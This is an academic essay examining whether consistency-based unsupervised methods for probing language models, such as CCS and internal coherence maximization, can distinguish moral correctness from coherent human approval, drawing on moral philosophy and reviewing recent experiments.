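A researcher can rule out majority approval by catching it in a contradiction, but a coherent model of approval has no contradictions to catch. If it passes every test that correctness passes, the tests cannot show which of the two a probe has found. The argument that this will happen has three premises:

1. The consistency constraints restrict only how verdicts fit together.
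2. It is possible to revise people's verdicts into a code that fits together.
3. A capable language model has reason to represent such a code, because it helps to predict what people write.

The conclusion is that the constraints do not favour correctness where it differs from this code. Christiano and colleagues described a similar rival for factual questions, the human simulator, which answers as a person would and so matches an honest reporter wherever people judge correctly.

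### Two codes that disagree about hens

Consider two simple moral codes:

- **The human-centred code:** an act is wrong if it makes a human being suffer seriously for a minor benefit, or if someone does it because they enjoy causing suffering.
- **The sentience code:** an act is wrong if it makes any creature that can feel pain suffer seriously for a minor benefit.

Amusement counts as a minor benefit.

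| Act | Human-centred code | Sentience code |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a child for fun | Wrong | Wrong |
| Beating a dog for fun | Wrong | Wrong |
| Making farm workers breathe toxic fumes so that eggs cost slightly less | Wrong | Wrong |
| Giving a dog painful treatment that saves its life | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Keeping hens in painfully cramped cages so that eggs cost slightly less | Not wrong | Wrong |

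Each code gives opposite verdicts on a claim and its denial. Neither names an individual, so both pass the name swap. Rewording a case does not change its verdict under either code, and every verdict follows from the code's own rule. A probe that reported either code's verdicts with full confidence would therefore have a total penalty of 0 on all five acts. The role swap could distinguish the codes, but only if the researcher decides that someone ought to imagine being in a hen's place, which people who accept the human-centred code would dispute.

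Suppose the human-centred code matches what most people think once they have removed their contradictions, and the sentience code is correct. The constraints do not distinguish this case from the reverse.

### Which premises are conceptual

The first premise follows from the definition of a consistency constraint, so a researcher can avoid it only by using a test that is not purely about consistency. For example, the researcher could leave species off the list of morally relevant properties. The hens and the farm workers would then count as alike, since both suffer seriously for slightly cheaper eggs, and the human-centred code would fail for treating them differently. But the researcher would have taken a side on the question they were using the probe to answer.

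The second premise has a conceptual part and an empirical part. A list of N yes-or-no claims has 2ᴺ possible sets of verdicts. If any of these sets satisfy the constraints, one or more of those must be closest to people's actual verdicts. Anyone who believes that correctness satisfies the constraints already accepts that at least one set does, so they can't deny that a coherent code exists without giving up on finding correctness this way. Arrhenius's theorems about population ethics don't rule out a coherent code, because they show only that nobody can keep all the conditions, and a coherent revision gives one of them up.

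Whether the revised code still resembles what people approve of is an empirical question. Making the verdicts on Ana's promise consistent meant overriding 80 of 200 answers. If coherence required changes on that scale everywhere, the revised code would poorly describe what people approve of.

The third premise is empirical and the least secure. Training rewards a language model for predicting what people write, including their contradictions, so representing their immediate reactions helps more directly than representing a cleaned-up version of them. But a few principles can summarise thousands of verdicts. People also often accuse one another of inconsistency in writing, as in court judgments, newspaper columns and philosophy papers. To predict how such an argument ends, it helps to represent which verdicts people give up under pressure and which they keep. Huang's finding that fairly stable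 stances lie behind models' unstable answers is consistent with this, but stability under rewording is only one of the constraints. None of the experiments described so far looked for a coherent model of approval in a language model's activations.

If the third premise is false, the constraints might single out correctness after all, but only in one of four situations.

| Does the model represent coherent approval? | Does it represent correctness? | What a search using the constraints could find |
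|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either one, depending on salience |
| Yes | No | Coherent approval |
| No | Yes | Correctness, if every other rival fails |
| No | No | Neither |

In the third situation, the model would represent correctness but not coherent approval. This is possible. A realist who thinks moral arguments tend to lead people to the truth could say that correctness helps predict how opinions change over decades. But a feature for the opinions themselves would help the model predict nearly every text about morality, so it would be surprising if a model had a feature for correctness but none for opinions.

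### How much follows

Some consistency constraints can still help. Suppose a researcher thinks that a probe has found one of four equally likely features: correctness, coherent approval, the raw majority verdict, or people's immediate reaction to the wording. The probability that it has found correctness is then 25 percent. If the probe's verdicts stay consistent under rewording and free of contradictions across enough suitable cases, the last two features are ruled out and that probability rises to 50 percent.

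But the probability of coherent approval also rises to 50 percent. If the researcher had started with 5 percent for correctness, 45 percent for coherent approval and 50 percent for the other two together, the same evidence would raise correctness to 10 percent and coherent approval to 90 percent. Both features were certain to pass, so passing multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays at one to nine.

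The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that consistency rules out only incoherent rivals to correctness. This is still useful, because an unsupervised search might easily return some of the features that consistency rules out.

### Consistent people with bizarre values

Coherence theories of justification face a similar problem. They hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest of a person's beliefs. The standard objection is that many internally coherent systems of belief contradict one another. A novelist can write a perfectly consistent history of an invented country, but nobody should believe it. Laurence BonJour, who defended a coherence theory in 1985, required a justified system to give weight to beliefs that arise spontaneously, as they do in perception. This is a sensible way to exclude fictional histories. In ethics, however, the obvious counterpart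 of an observation is a spontaneous verdict on a case, so the same requirement would tie the system more closely to approval.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, ran into the problem in moral philosophy. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) attributes to him the view that utilitarianism and rational egoism (which tells each person to pursue their own good) are each coherent, but that practical reason as a whole is not, because it endorses both. Sidgwick also held that moral intuition, once made coherent, supports utilitarianism, according to a London Review of Books review of Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*. These views are compatible, because coherence might lead most people from their ordinary opinions to utilitarianism without ruling out consistent egoism.

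A more extreme example, and the best known, is the ideally coherent Caligula, a Roman emperor who wants to make other people suffer and whose values contain no contradictions. Gibbard (1999) used this case in *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Christine Korsgaard's Kantian ethics. The philosopher Sharon Street has collected similar characters, including a man who spends his life counting blades of grass. Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, calls this variety of consistent outlooks "coherent moral diversity". A feature that tracked Caligula's code would satisfy the constraints as well as one that tracked correctness. It would worry a researcher less than a feature that tracked coherent approval, though, because the way it classified beating a child for fun would show that it didn't track correctness.

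Some philosophers think certain values are irrational even when consistent. Parfit's example, from 1984, is a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that he looks much less irrational once we imagine him in detail. If his preferences change at midnight, so that he bitterly regrets his choice on the Tuesday, he resembles several people in conflict with one another. If they don't change, he may feel the pain on Tuesdays with the detachment of a monk walking on hot coals, in which case he hardly suffers.

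Richard Yetter Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that a detached man has an ordinary reason to prefer Tuesdays, because they hurt less. To test for real indifference, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce the same suffering on any day. The man must choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday that he believes is a Wednesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, he must choose the first, which seems as irrational as ever.

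Chappell's version is the better test, but it does not show that the man contradicts himself, because he applies the same rule every week. He would violate a universalizability constraint only if the researcher had already decided that the day of the week is irrelevant to how much pain matters. Nearly everyone would agree to that, but many people would not agree that species is irrelevant.

### Parfit against Street

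Parfit and Street draw opposite lessons from such characters. Street concludes that what a person has reason to do depends on the values they start with, while Parfit believed that some things matter whatever anyone's values are. In *Normativity*, Parfit (2006) rejects Hare's view that to call something important is only to express concern about it. He argues that people who say an act really is wrong are making a claim about the act, and that an objectivist means that the act has the property of being wrong. On this view, Caligula could be completely mistaken even if he were perfectly consistent.

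Street objects that a realist would then need extraordinary luck to hold the true moral outlook. There are countless coherent outlooks, and the causes of ours, such as natural selection, would not have tended to steer us towards the true one. Believing that we have it is like believing, without evidence, that one has won the New York lottery. Chappell answers that lottery tickets have equal chances because a random mechanism picks the winner, and no such mechanism picked the moral truth. We can reasonably think it far more probable that pain is bad than that pain is good. On Chappell's view, outlooks that favour pain are "just wrong on the substance", even if they have the same structure as ours.

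This is a good defence of moral knowledge, but it doesn't help someone relying on consistency. The researcher may reasonably prefer a feature that marks cruelty as wrong to one that marks it as right, but that preference comes from a moral judgment, not from the constraints. Parfit compared the sceptic to a despot who demands proof that a clock is telling the right time, but forbids any assumptions about what the right time is. Nobody could provide that proof, even if the clock were right. A researcher who tries to identify correctness from consistency alone has accepted the same restriction, because they can't assume anything about which moral claims are correct.

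Realism also leaves a practical difficulty. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, imagines two communities with rival words for what one should do. One community's word applies to killing one person to save five, and the other's to letting the five die. Even if both communities knew everything about the properties these words pick out, they would still disagree about what to do. Similarly, a researcher with one probe for each code in the table could know exactly which acts each probe marks as wrong and still have to decide what to do about the hens.

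### If correctness is what survives scrutiny

Constructivists can deny that coherent approval and correctness differ. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's definition, on which something is a reason for a person if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. If correctness consists in withstanding this scrutiny, then making people's judgments fully coherent makes them correct, and a probe that found these coherent judgments would have found correctness.

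How far this helps depends on the kind of constructivism. Street's Humean version makes a person's reasons depend on contingent starting points, so an ideally coherent Caligula has conclusive reasons to torture people. Ana's reasons likewise depend on her own values, and a coherent model of what most people approve of would be right about them only if her values resembled theirs. Most readers' values probably do, because human beings have a good deal in common. But the probe would identify what typical people are committed to, and someone who cared more about hens than they do could consistently reject its verdict.

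Street allowed one exception, that constructivism itself follows from every possible standpoint. Guardo argues against even this exception, because Street's case for constructivism uses rules about evidence that a peculiar enough thinker could reject. Guardo imagines a woman who usually believes what the evidence makes likely but thinks she should not when the conclusion would make her severely depressed. If Guardo is right, there may be no conclusion that every coherent standpoint shares.

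Korsgaard's version is a form of Kantian constructivism, which holds that moral obligations bind all rational beings and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most ambitious kind of constructivism. In outline, she argues that a person who acts for reasons must treat their own ends as worth pursuing. Those ends have worth because the person chose them, so the person must value their own capacity to choose. Because reasons are not private, they must also value that capacity in everyone else. On this view, Caligula only appears coherent, because he depends on a value that he denies in his victims.

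Humeans find the last step unconvincing, since Caligula seems able to value his own choices without valuing anyone else's. If the argument does succeed, full coherence would rule out far more than the negation rule, framing invariance and the other constraints do, so a researcher would have to build Korsgaard's argument into the penalties to get the benefit. Even then, the contested case might remain, because philosophers who agree that morality follows from rational agency can disagree about how to treat a hen. Kant held that our duties concerning animals are really duties to human beings, whereas Korsgaard argued in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that we owe duties to the animals themselves.

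Michael Smith reached a similar position through a different argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He holds that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having coherent, unified desires. Smith also claims that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation. Without this convergence, he argues, there would be no moral reasons of the kind people take themselves to have. His evidence is that moral arguments tend to produce agreement.

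If Smith is right, coherent approval and correctness must eventually converge, but not necessarily at the coherent model of approval, which satisfies a short list of constraints with as few changes as possible. People who had never learned how caged hens live could have a perfectly coherent code that they would reject if they were better informed. The convergence claim is also a strong assumption. In the equilibrium models of Beisbart and colleagues, people can start from different judgments and end in different, equally coherent positions, although those models left out most of what Smith means by full rationality.

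### Adding constraints until few codes survive

Another reply is that many weak constraints could together single out the correct set of verdicts. Twenty yes-or-no claims allow 1,048,576 sets of verdicts. If each new constraint eliminated half of the remaining sets, 19 constraints would leave two, and a researcher might hope that a twentieth would leave only the correct one.

The trouble is that coherent approval can change with the list of constraints. Suppose 100 people judge three claims:

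- P: It is wrong to make an animal suffer seriously for a minor benefit. (90 accept)
- F: Keeping hens in cramped cages makes them suffer seriously for a minor benefit. (95 accept)
- V: Keeping hens in cramped cages is wrong. (30 accept)

If the only constraints are negation and framing invariance, and the majority verdicts don't change with the wording, those verdicts can all stand and coherent approval marks the cages as not wrong. The researcher then requires verdicts on acts to agree with principles. Rejecting P would override 90 answers, rejecting F would override 95, and accepting V would override only 70. Coherent approval therefore accepts V, which overrides the fewest answers, and now marks the cages as wrong. The extra constraint has replaced one version of the rival with another.

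The best argument for adding constraints is that a feature inside a language model doesn't change when a researcher thinks of a new test, whereas a definition can be revised to pass it. The model learned about approval from text in which most people go on eating cheap eggs. Its approval feature might satisfy the kinds of consistency that people notice and enforce on each other, but fail a requirement that hardly anybody has considered. A researcher could therefore look for obscure constraints, but this works only if correctness satisfies them and the model represents correctness. It also becomes less promising as models improve, if more capable models represent approval more systematically.

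Constraints that could separate the two codes in the table are easy to find but hard to justify. One is the requirement to ignore species. Another is a preference for simplicity, since the sentience code has one clause and the human-centred code has two. But the code "Nothing is wrong" is simpler than either and also passes every consistency test. The preference would have to be weak enough not to select that code but strong enough to settle the case of hens. It is hard to see how anyone could set its strength without looking at the verdicts it produced.

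### Do formal intuitions lead towards the truth?

In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) gives a more specific reason for optimism. He is a realist who thinks that all moral knowledge rests on intuitions, meaning the way things seem before reasoning, but that some intuitions deserve more trust than others. Intuitions about cases can be biased by emotion, upbringing, self-interest and evolution. Intuitions about very general principles are less prone to these biases, but people tend to accept such principles after thinking only of typical examples.

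Huemer considers one group of intuitions unusually trustworthy. Formal intuitions limit how evaluations can fit together without evaluating anything themselves. His examples include:

- If one outcome beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third.
- If two things are identical in every non-evaluative respect, they are morally indistinguishable.
- If it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, then it is wrong to do both.

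Neither natural selection nor a desire for cheap eggs seems likely to have produced a belief in the first of these. If formal intuitions are more reliable than verdicts on cases, imposing them should correct some of those verdicts and move approval towards correctness.

Huemer illustrates this with two acts, each of which harms one person for the greater benefit of another:

| | Effect on the first person | Effect on the second person |
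|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −1 | +2 |
| Act 2 | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

Many people think it is wrong to harm one person in certain ways to give someone else a slightly greater benefit. On that view, two acts could each be wrong by itself, one harming the first person to benefit the second and the other doing the reverse. Doing both seems permissible, because both people end up better off, but the third formal intuition implies that doing both is wrong. At least one of these intuitions must be rejected, and Huemer tentatively suggests that it might be the objection to harming.

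The example also shows why removing a contradiction need not bring anyone closer to the truth. The two acts are mirror images, so universalizability requires the same verdict on each. That leaves two simple repairs. People can accept both acts, which changes two verdicts, or condemn the combination, which changes one. Suppose that consequentialism is correct and neither the acts nor the combination is wrong. Two of the three original verdicts were then mistaken. The smaller repair makes all three mistaken, while the larger one corrects both errors. Weighting verdicts by confidence would favour the larger repair if people were sure enough that the combination is permissible, but the outcome would then depend on whether they were most confident in the correct verdicts.

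Formal intuitions can mislead as well. Suppose each of two drugs is dangerous alone, but together they cure the patient. It is wrong to give only one of them, but not wrong to give both. The third intuition, read in the simplest way, implies that giving both is wrong. Huemer also states a more careful version, on which doing both A and B is wrong if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B given that one does A. This avoids the problem, because giving the second drug is fine once the patient has had the first. Still, the simple version looked obvious until someone thought of the drug case, and Huemer finds the same weakness in other general principles.

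Huemer also argues that coherence can be evidence of truth. Street had compared moral reflection to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools, since we can only assess our moral judgments by means of others that may be equally distorted. Huemer replies with an example in which a detective separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same licence plate, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, yet the detective can be confident in the repeated plate. With six letters or digits there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible plates, and the witnesses form 15 pairs, so the chance of a match by random guessing is about one in 145 million. Similarly, if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, the accurate ones would tend to agree with each other and the rest would not.

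The calculation assumes that the witnesses have not spoken to each other. People learn their moral views from one another, and a language model learns from what they write, so extensive agreement could reflect a shared prejudice. Huemer accepts that biases push intuitions in particular directions, and proposes discounting intuitions that flatter one's own society, promote reproduction or serve one's own interests. By that standard, people who buy eggs should distrust their intuition that cramped cages are acceptable.

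This screening may be the most promising part of Huemer's method, but it relies on facts about where verdicts come from, so it is not a consistency constraint. Huemer points out that learning that an intuition comes from self-interest removes a reason to believe it but gives no reason to believe the opposite. Huemer also grants that formal intuitions "are not sufficient to generate any substantive ethical system", although they can rule out some attractive combinations of views. Neither code in the table violates any of the three formal intuitions listed above, so they do not settle the question of the hens.

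## Experiments that label moral claims by coherence

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels that make one another likely, much as Huemer's detective trusted the licence plate that two separate witnesses had reported. Like CCS, it needs no labels from people, but it uses the words a model predicts instead of the model's activations. Researchers have run ICM on moral claims, and its labels were accurate when measured against crowdworkers' opinions.

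### How ICM labels a dataset

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) designed ICM for pretrained models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots. ICM takes a list of claims x₁, x₂ and so on, and gives each a label y, either "True" or "False". The score for a whole set of labels has two parts.

The first part is mutual predictability. ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records how probable the model finds the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

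mutual predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Take four acts from the comparison of the human-centred code and the sentience code: beating a child for fun, beating a dog for fun, making farm workers breathe toxic fumes for cheaper eggs, and caging hens for cheaper eggs. Both codes label the first three "wrong". Suppose a model, shown those three labels, gives a probability of 0.7 to "not wrong" and 0.3 to "wrong" for caging hens, and that it gives each of the other three labels a probability of 0.95 under the human-centred code and 0.97 under the sentience code.

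| Code | Calculation | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred | 3 ln 0.95 + ln 0.7 | −0.51 |
| Sentience | 3 ln 0.97 + ln 0.3 | −1.30 |

Scores nearer to 0 are better, so ICM would choose the human-centred code. The hen case determines that choice, and the model's 0.7 comes from its training text.

The second part is a penalty for contradictions. Without it, ICM could label every claim "True", which would make each label easy to predict from the rest. The researcher therefore supplies simple rules, such as that two different answers to one sum cannot both be true. The combined score is

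U = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

where α is usually 50. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so a contradiction costs only as much as a drop of 2/50 = 0.04 in mutual predictability. With natural logarithms, that is one label's probability falling from 0.50 to 0.48. Such a light penalty may explain why Wen and colleagues found that maximising U still left many contradictions. They added a separate step to repair them.

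A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, too many to check, so ICM searches one claim at a time:

1. It labels a few claims at random, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, usually an unlabelled one with a logical connection to a claim it has already labelled. It can also return to a labelled claim.
3. It gives this claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the others.
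4. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the one with the highest U.
5. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search.

The last step lets the search escape from early mistakes. With the published settings, T is 10 at the first iteration and about 1.8 at the hundredth, so the chance of keeping a change that lowers U by 5 falls from 61 percent to 6 percent.

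### Results on questions with known answers

Wen and colleagues trained models on their own ICM labels and compared them with models trained on reference labels.

| Task | ICM | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Marking answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
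| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

On Alpaca, each reference label used in training came from one person, while the test answers were majority votes among four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority vote better than training on individual people's labels did, which supports its use as a method of finding what people approve of.

Success on TruthfulQA seems to be better evidence that a method finds truth, because many people believe the wrong answers. But well-informed writers reject the same myths, so a model could also succeed by predicting what they would say. The test also leaks information about the correct labels, according to *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues. Its consistency rule depends on which answers to a question share a reference label, so a model that recognises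 one answer as false can label the others correctly without judging them.

ICM can also be more accurate than human raters. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it picked out the man's about 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for human annotators. The model had presumably seen plenty of text whose authors mentioned their gender, but there is no comparable evidence of which moral claims are correct.

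Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that one as better. The instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The sun rule is simple and consistent, so consistency alone is not enough for ICM to find a rule. The concept must also already be salient to the model. ICM would have the same difficulty finding a moral truth that had left no trace in how people write about right and wrong.

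It is unclear how much of ICM's success comes from mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues consider it the most important part. When they removed the logical rules, accuracy fell only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca ICM almost always ended up giving every example the same label. Shrivastava and colleagues, however, came close to the results obtained with reference labels on GSM8K and Alpaca without using mutual predictability. They took the model's first answers, made them consistent with the logical rules and trained on the result. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the search finished.

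Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their simple methods may fail in applications where "some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong", which are the cases that matter most in morality.

### ICM on moral claims

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ran ICM on four pretrained models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B). They drew 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Commonsense Norm Bank and 1,024 from each of four parts of ETHICS. One Norm Bank item is the claim that it is polite to quit a job without notice.

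On the Norm Bank sample, ICM's labels matched the crowdworkers' at least 81 percent of the time for every model. When the researchers asked the pretrained models directly, the smaller Llama was barely better than chance and the larger one reached about 75 percent. The chatbot versions did better than the pretrained models but worse than ICM, even when the prompt included many labelled examples. For every model except the smaller Llama, training on ICM's labels worked slightly better than training on human labels.

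The gains on ETHICS varied by subject. On commonsense morality, which asks whether the writer of a short scenario did something clearly wrong, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 percent for the smaller Llama and from 67 to 96 percent for Mistral. On questions about justice and duty, it rose from about 58 to 80 percent for the smaller Llama. The utilitarian items improved much less:

| Model | Asked directly | ICM |
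|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. The items suggest a simpler explanation. In one, the writer plays hide and seek with a younger brother, who either giggles whenever he is caught or gets tired enough to nap without whining. The model has to say which version is more pleasant, but people could easily disagree about that, and neither answer is a moral judgment. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that models find utilitarian reasoning hard.

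The two benchmarks are also less independent than they look, because the Norm Bank includes items from the commonsense part of ETHICS.

Alizadeh and colleagues also used 4,000 ICM labels as the starting point for a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. The reward model matched 71.3 to 75.4 percent of Norm Bank labels not used in its training, nearly as many as one trained on human labels. ICM can therefore replace much of crowdworkers' work if the aim is to reproduce their judgments.

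### What 81 percent agreement leaves open

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities. Their results show that these models contain a lot of information about crowdworkers' moral verdicts and ICM can extract it without labels. But agreement with crowdworkers cannot show whether ICM recovered approval or correctness.

In the earlier example, the crowd is mistaken about 30 of 1,000 claims. Two quite different sets of ICM labels could each agree with the crowd on 810 claims.

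| ICM's labels | Agreement on the 30 mistaken labels | Agreement on the other 970 | Agreement with the crowd | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the crowd's mistakes | 30 | 780 | 81% | 78% |
| Correct the crowd's mistakes | 0 | 810 | 81% | 84% |

The accuracy figure is the same in both rows. A perfectly correct set of labels would score 97 percent, so a higher score would be evidence that some labels are wrong. In the real Norm Bank sample, 81 percent agreement leaves about 385 disagreements, and ICM could have been right and the crowd wrong in some of them.

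### Rights across identity groups

One test uses 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its standard, rather than crowd labels. It combines them with 213 groups, such as women, refugees, Buddhists and people from Norway, to make 8,094 claims. Each claim comes in two forms, one about the world as it is ("women have the right to equal pay") and one about how it should be ("women should have the right to equal pay"). A model fails when it denies someone a right or accepts a violation.

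On average, the pretrained models failed on 11.97 percent of claims when asked directly, and the chatbots on 9.85 percent. ICM's labels failed on 4.1 percent. ICM reduced failures by more than 60 percent for categories such as race, appearance and socioeconomic status, and reduced them least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

Some of these failures may not be moral errors. "People from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own" is plausible as a moral claim but false as a description of what North Korea allows. The test also counts a model as failing if it accepts that refugees "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled", although this happens to many of them. All the models failed less often on the "should" versions, which lack this ambiguity. Alizadeh and colleagues take this difference as a sign that models have learned people's aspirations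 against bias.

The improvement under ICM probably comes largely from the design of the dataset, which has 213 sentences for each right that differ only in the group they name. If a model labels "should have the right to education" as true for 200 groups, those labels make "true" easy to predict for the other 13. ICM therefore tends to remove exceptions, much as a universalizability constraint would if the list of relevant properties left out identity. In a society whose writers denied education to most of the groups, ICM could instead label the sentence false for the remaining groups too.

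The result is still some evidence, beyond the accuracy figures, that ICM does more than copy a model's immediate reactions to wording, since it can make a scattered pattern of verdicts more uniform. But the result fits a coherent model of approval as well as it fits correctness, because support for equal rights is a common theme in human writing.

### When another feature is more salient than truth

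In ordinary benchmarks, truth may be the most salient difference between the answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets in which it is not. They tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods. They also used bootstrapping in place of ICM. In bootstrapping, a model labels the data, then relabels it after seeing some of its own labels as examples. Earlier work had found that bootstrapping was about as accurate as ICM and used much less compute.

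The first dataset paired a correct solution to each GSM8K problem with an incorrect one. Canavan and colleagues then added a distracting feature to one of the two, chosen at random. Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct solution.

| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| "A professor said the answer is ..." | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
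| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

This extends the earlier experiments with simulated opinions to more methods. The researchers chose the professor's answer at random, so it was uninformative here, but professors are usually right about school mathematics. A model influenced by the remark might therefore still be estimating which answer is correct, using the remark as evidence.

The results on the second dataset are harder to explain in that way. It contains political statements from a fact-checking website, labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked which statements were left-wing, all the methods mostly followed political leaning. When it asked which were factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt asked which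 online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

Asking for a concept by name therefore does not ensure that an unsupervised method will find it. In the moral experiments, the prompt asked whether a claim was true. That wording may do little to direct the search towards correctness if people's approval of an act is more salient to the model than whether the act is right.

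### Political values among mathematics problems

Canavan and colleagues also tested what happens when some of the questions have no objective answer. They mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with liberal and conservative claims about what should be done, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low, and political claims in between.

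They used two measures on Llama 3.1 70B. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The second is relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½V(M) / [½V(M) + ½V(P) + ¼(difference in means)²]

V(M) and V(P) are the variances of the mathematics and politics scores. The measure is 50 percent if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and 100 percent if every political claim gets the average mathematics score.

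Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8, but no method that worked without reference labels for this dataset reached a relative confidence of 60 percent. If the two averages are equal, a figure below 60 percent means the political scores vary at least two-thirds as much as the mathematics scores. The measure can also be low because the averages differ, and some methods had learned only to tell mathematics from politics. Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing such different subjects is unrealistic and helped cause that failure.

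*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that bootstrapping failed by labelling all the politically liberal answers correct. Someone who thinks those answers are right would not call this a failure. But labelling all the conservative answers correct would have been just as orderly, so a preference for orderly labels cannot explain the choice. The choice must have come from the model, perhaps because liberal answers were more common in its training text or because it associated them with reliable writers.

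This matters for moral claims because the method applied one political camp's view throughout, rather than the public's average opinion.

### Two partial remedies

As a first remedy, Canavan and colleagues tried ensembling, combining the scores of 128 or 256 probes in the hope that at least one had found the right feature. In one version, a probe counted positively if it agreed with the running total on more than half the examples, and negatively otherwise.

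The second was to add easy examples with known answers, in this case statements about which of two numbers is larger. A probe could train on these and on the CCS loss together. An ensemble could also give more weight to probes that did better on the easy examples. Under the published formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on them gets e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

Both remedies sometimes helped. For instance, the PCA ensembles tracked factual accuracy on the political statements but did not solve the problem with online comments. No method performed reliably on all the challenges.

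For moral claims, the easy examples would have to be claims such as "It is wrong to beat a child for fun". They could help to exclude features such as political leaning or tone, but not to separate correctness from approval, because the two coincide on easy claims. If one probe tracked correctness perfectly and another tracked approval perfectly, both would have an AUROC of 1 on the easy examples and would get equal weights.

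### Coherence as compression

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a mathematical explanation of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of labels by adding the labels one at a time:

coherence = log₂ P(y₁ | x₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | x₂, first labelled claim) + ...

If the order of the claims makes no difference, the sum is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole set of labels. A set with probability 1/8 has a coherence of −3. By a standard result in information theory, an efficient code needs 3 bits to record that set. The most coherent labels are therefore the ones the pretrained model can compress into the fewest bits.

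They also prove that compressible answers generalise more predictably. Suppose a researcher has N reference labels for randomly chosen questions. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between a set of answers' accuracy on those questions and its accuracy on all questions is at most

√[(2 × bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 23 percentage points for answers that take 50 bits to record, and 15 points for answers that take 20.

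Qiu and colleagues also prove a theorem about which model should measure compressibility. For methods that fit some reference labels while penalising long descriptions, a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model is as close as possible to the process that generates the reference answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available choice because it has learned from the largest sample.

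These results have limits, most of which Qiu and colleagues state. The last theorem covers only worst cases, and a better worst-case guarantee does not make a method the best in practice. Real models satisfy the assumption about order only approximately. Methods like ICM search without reference labels, and only an informal argument supports the conjecture that maximising coherence alone achieves the same thing as fitting labels with a penalty. ICM also closely resembles coherence optimization but is not an exact case of it, because it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

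### If the text records approval

In the theorems, none of which is about morality, accuracy means agreement with reference answers, whatever their source. In mathematics, the reference answers are true. If the reference answers to moral questions are crowdworkers' verdicts, the theorems are about predicting those verdicts.

Qiu and colleagues do not prove the further inference that ICM will find what people approve of when it runs on moral claims. The inference is plausible because pretraining text records what people say about right and wrong, so the labels that compress best under a pretrained model will reflect patterns in what people say. But the most compressible pattern need not be the most popular one.

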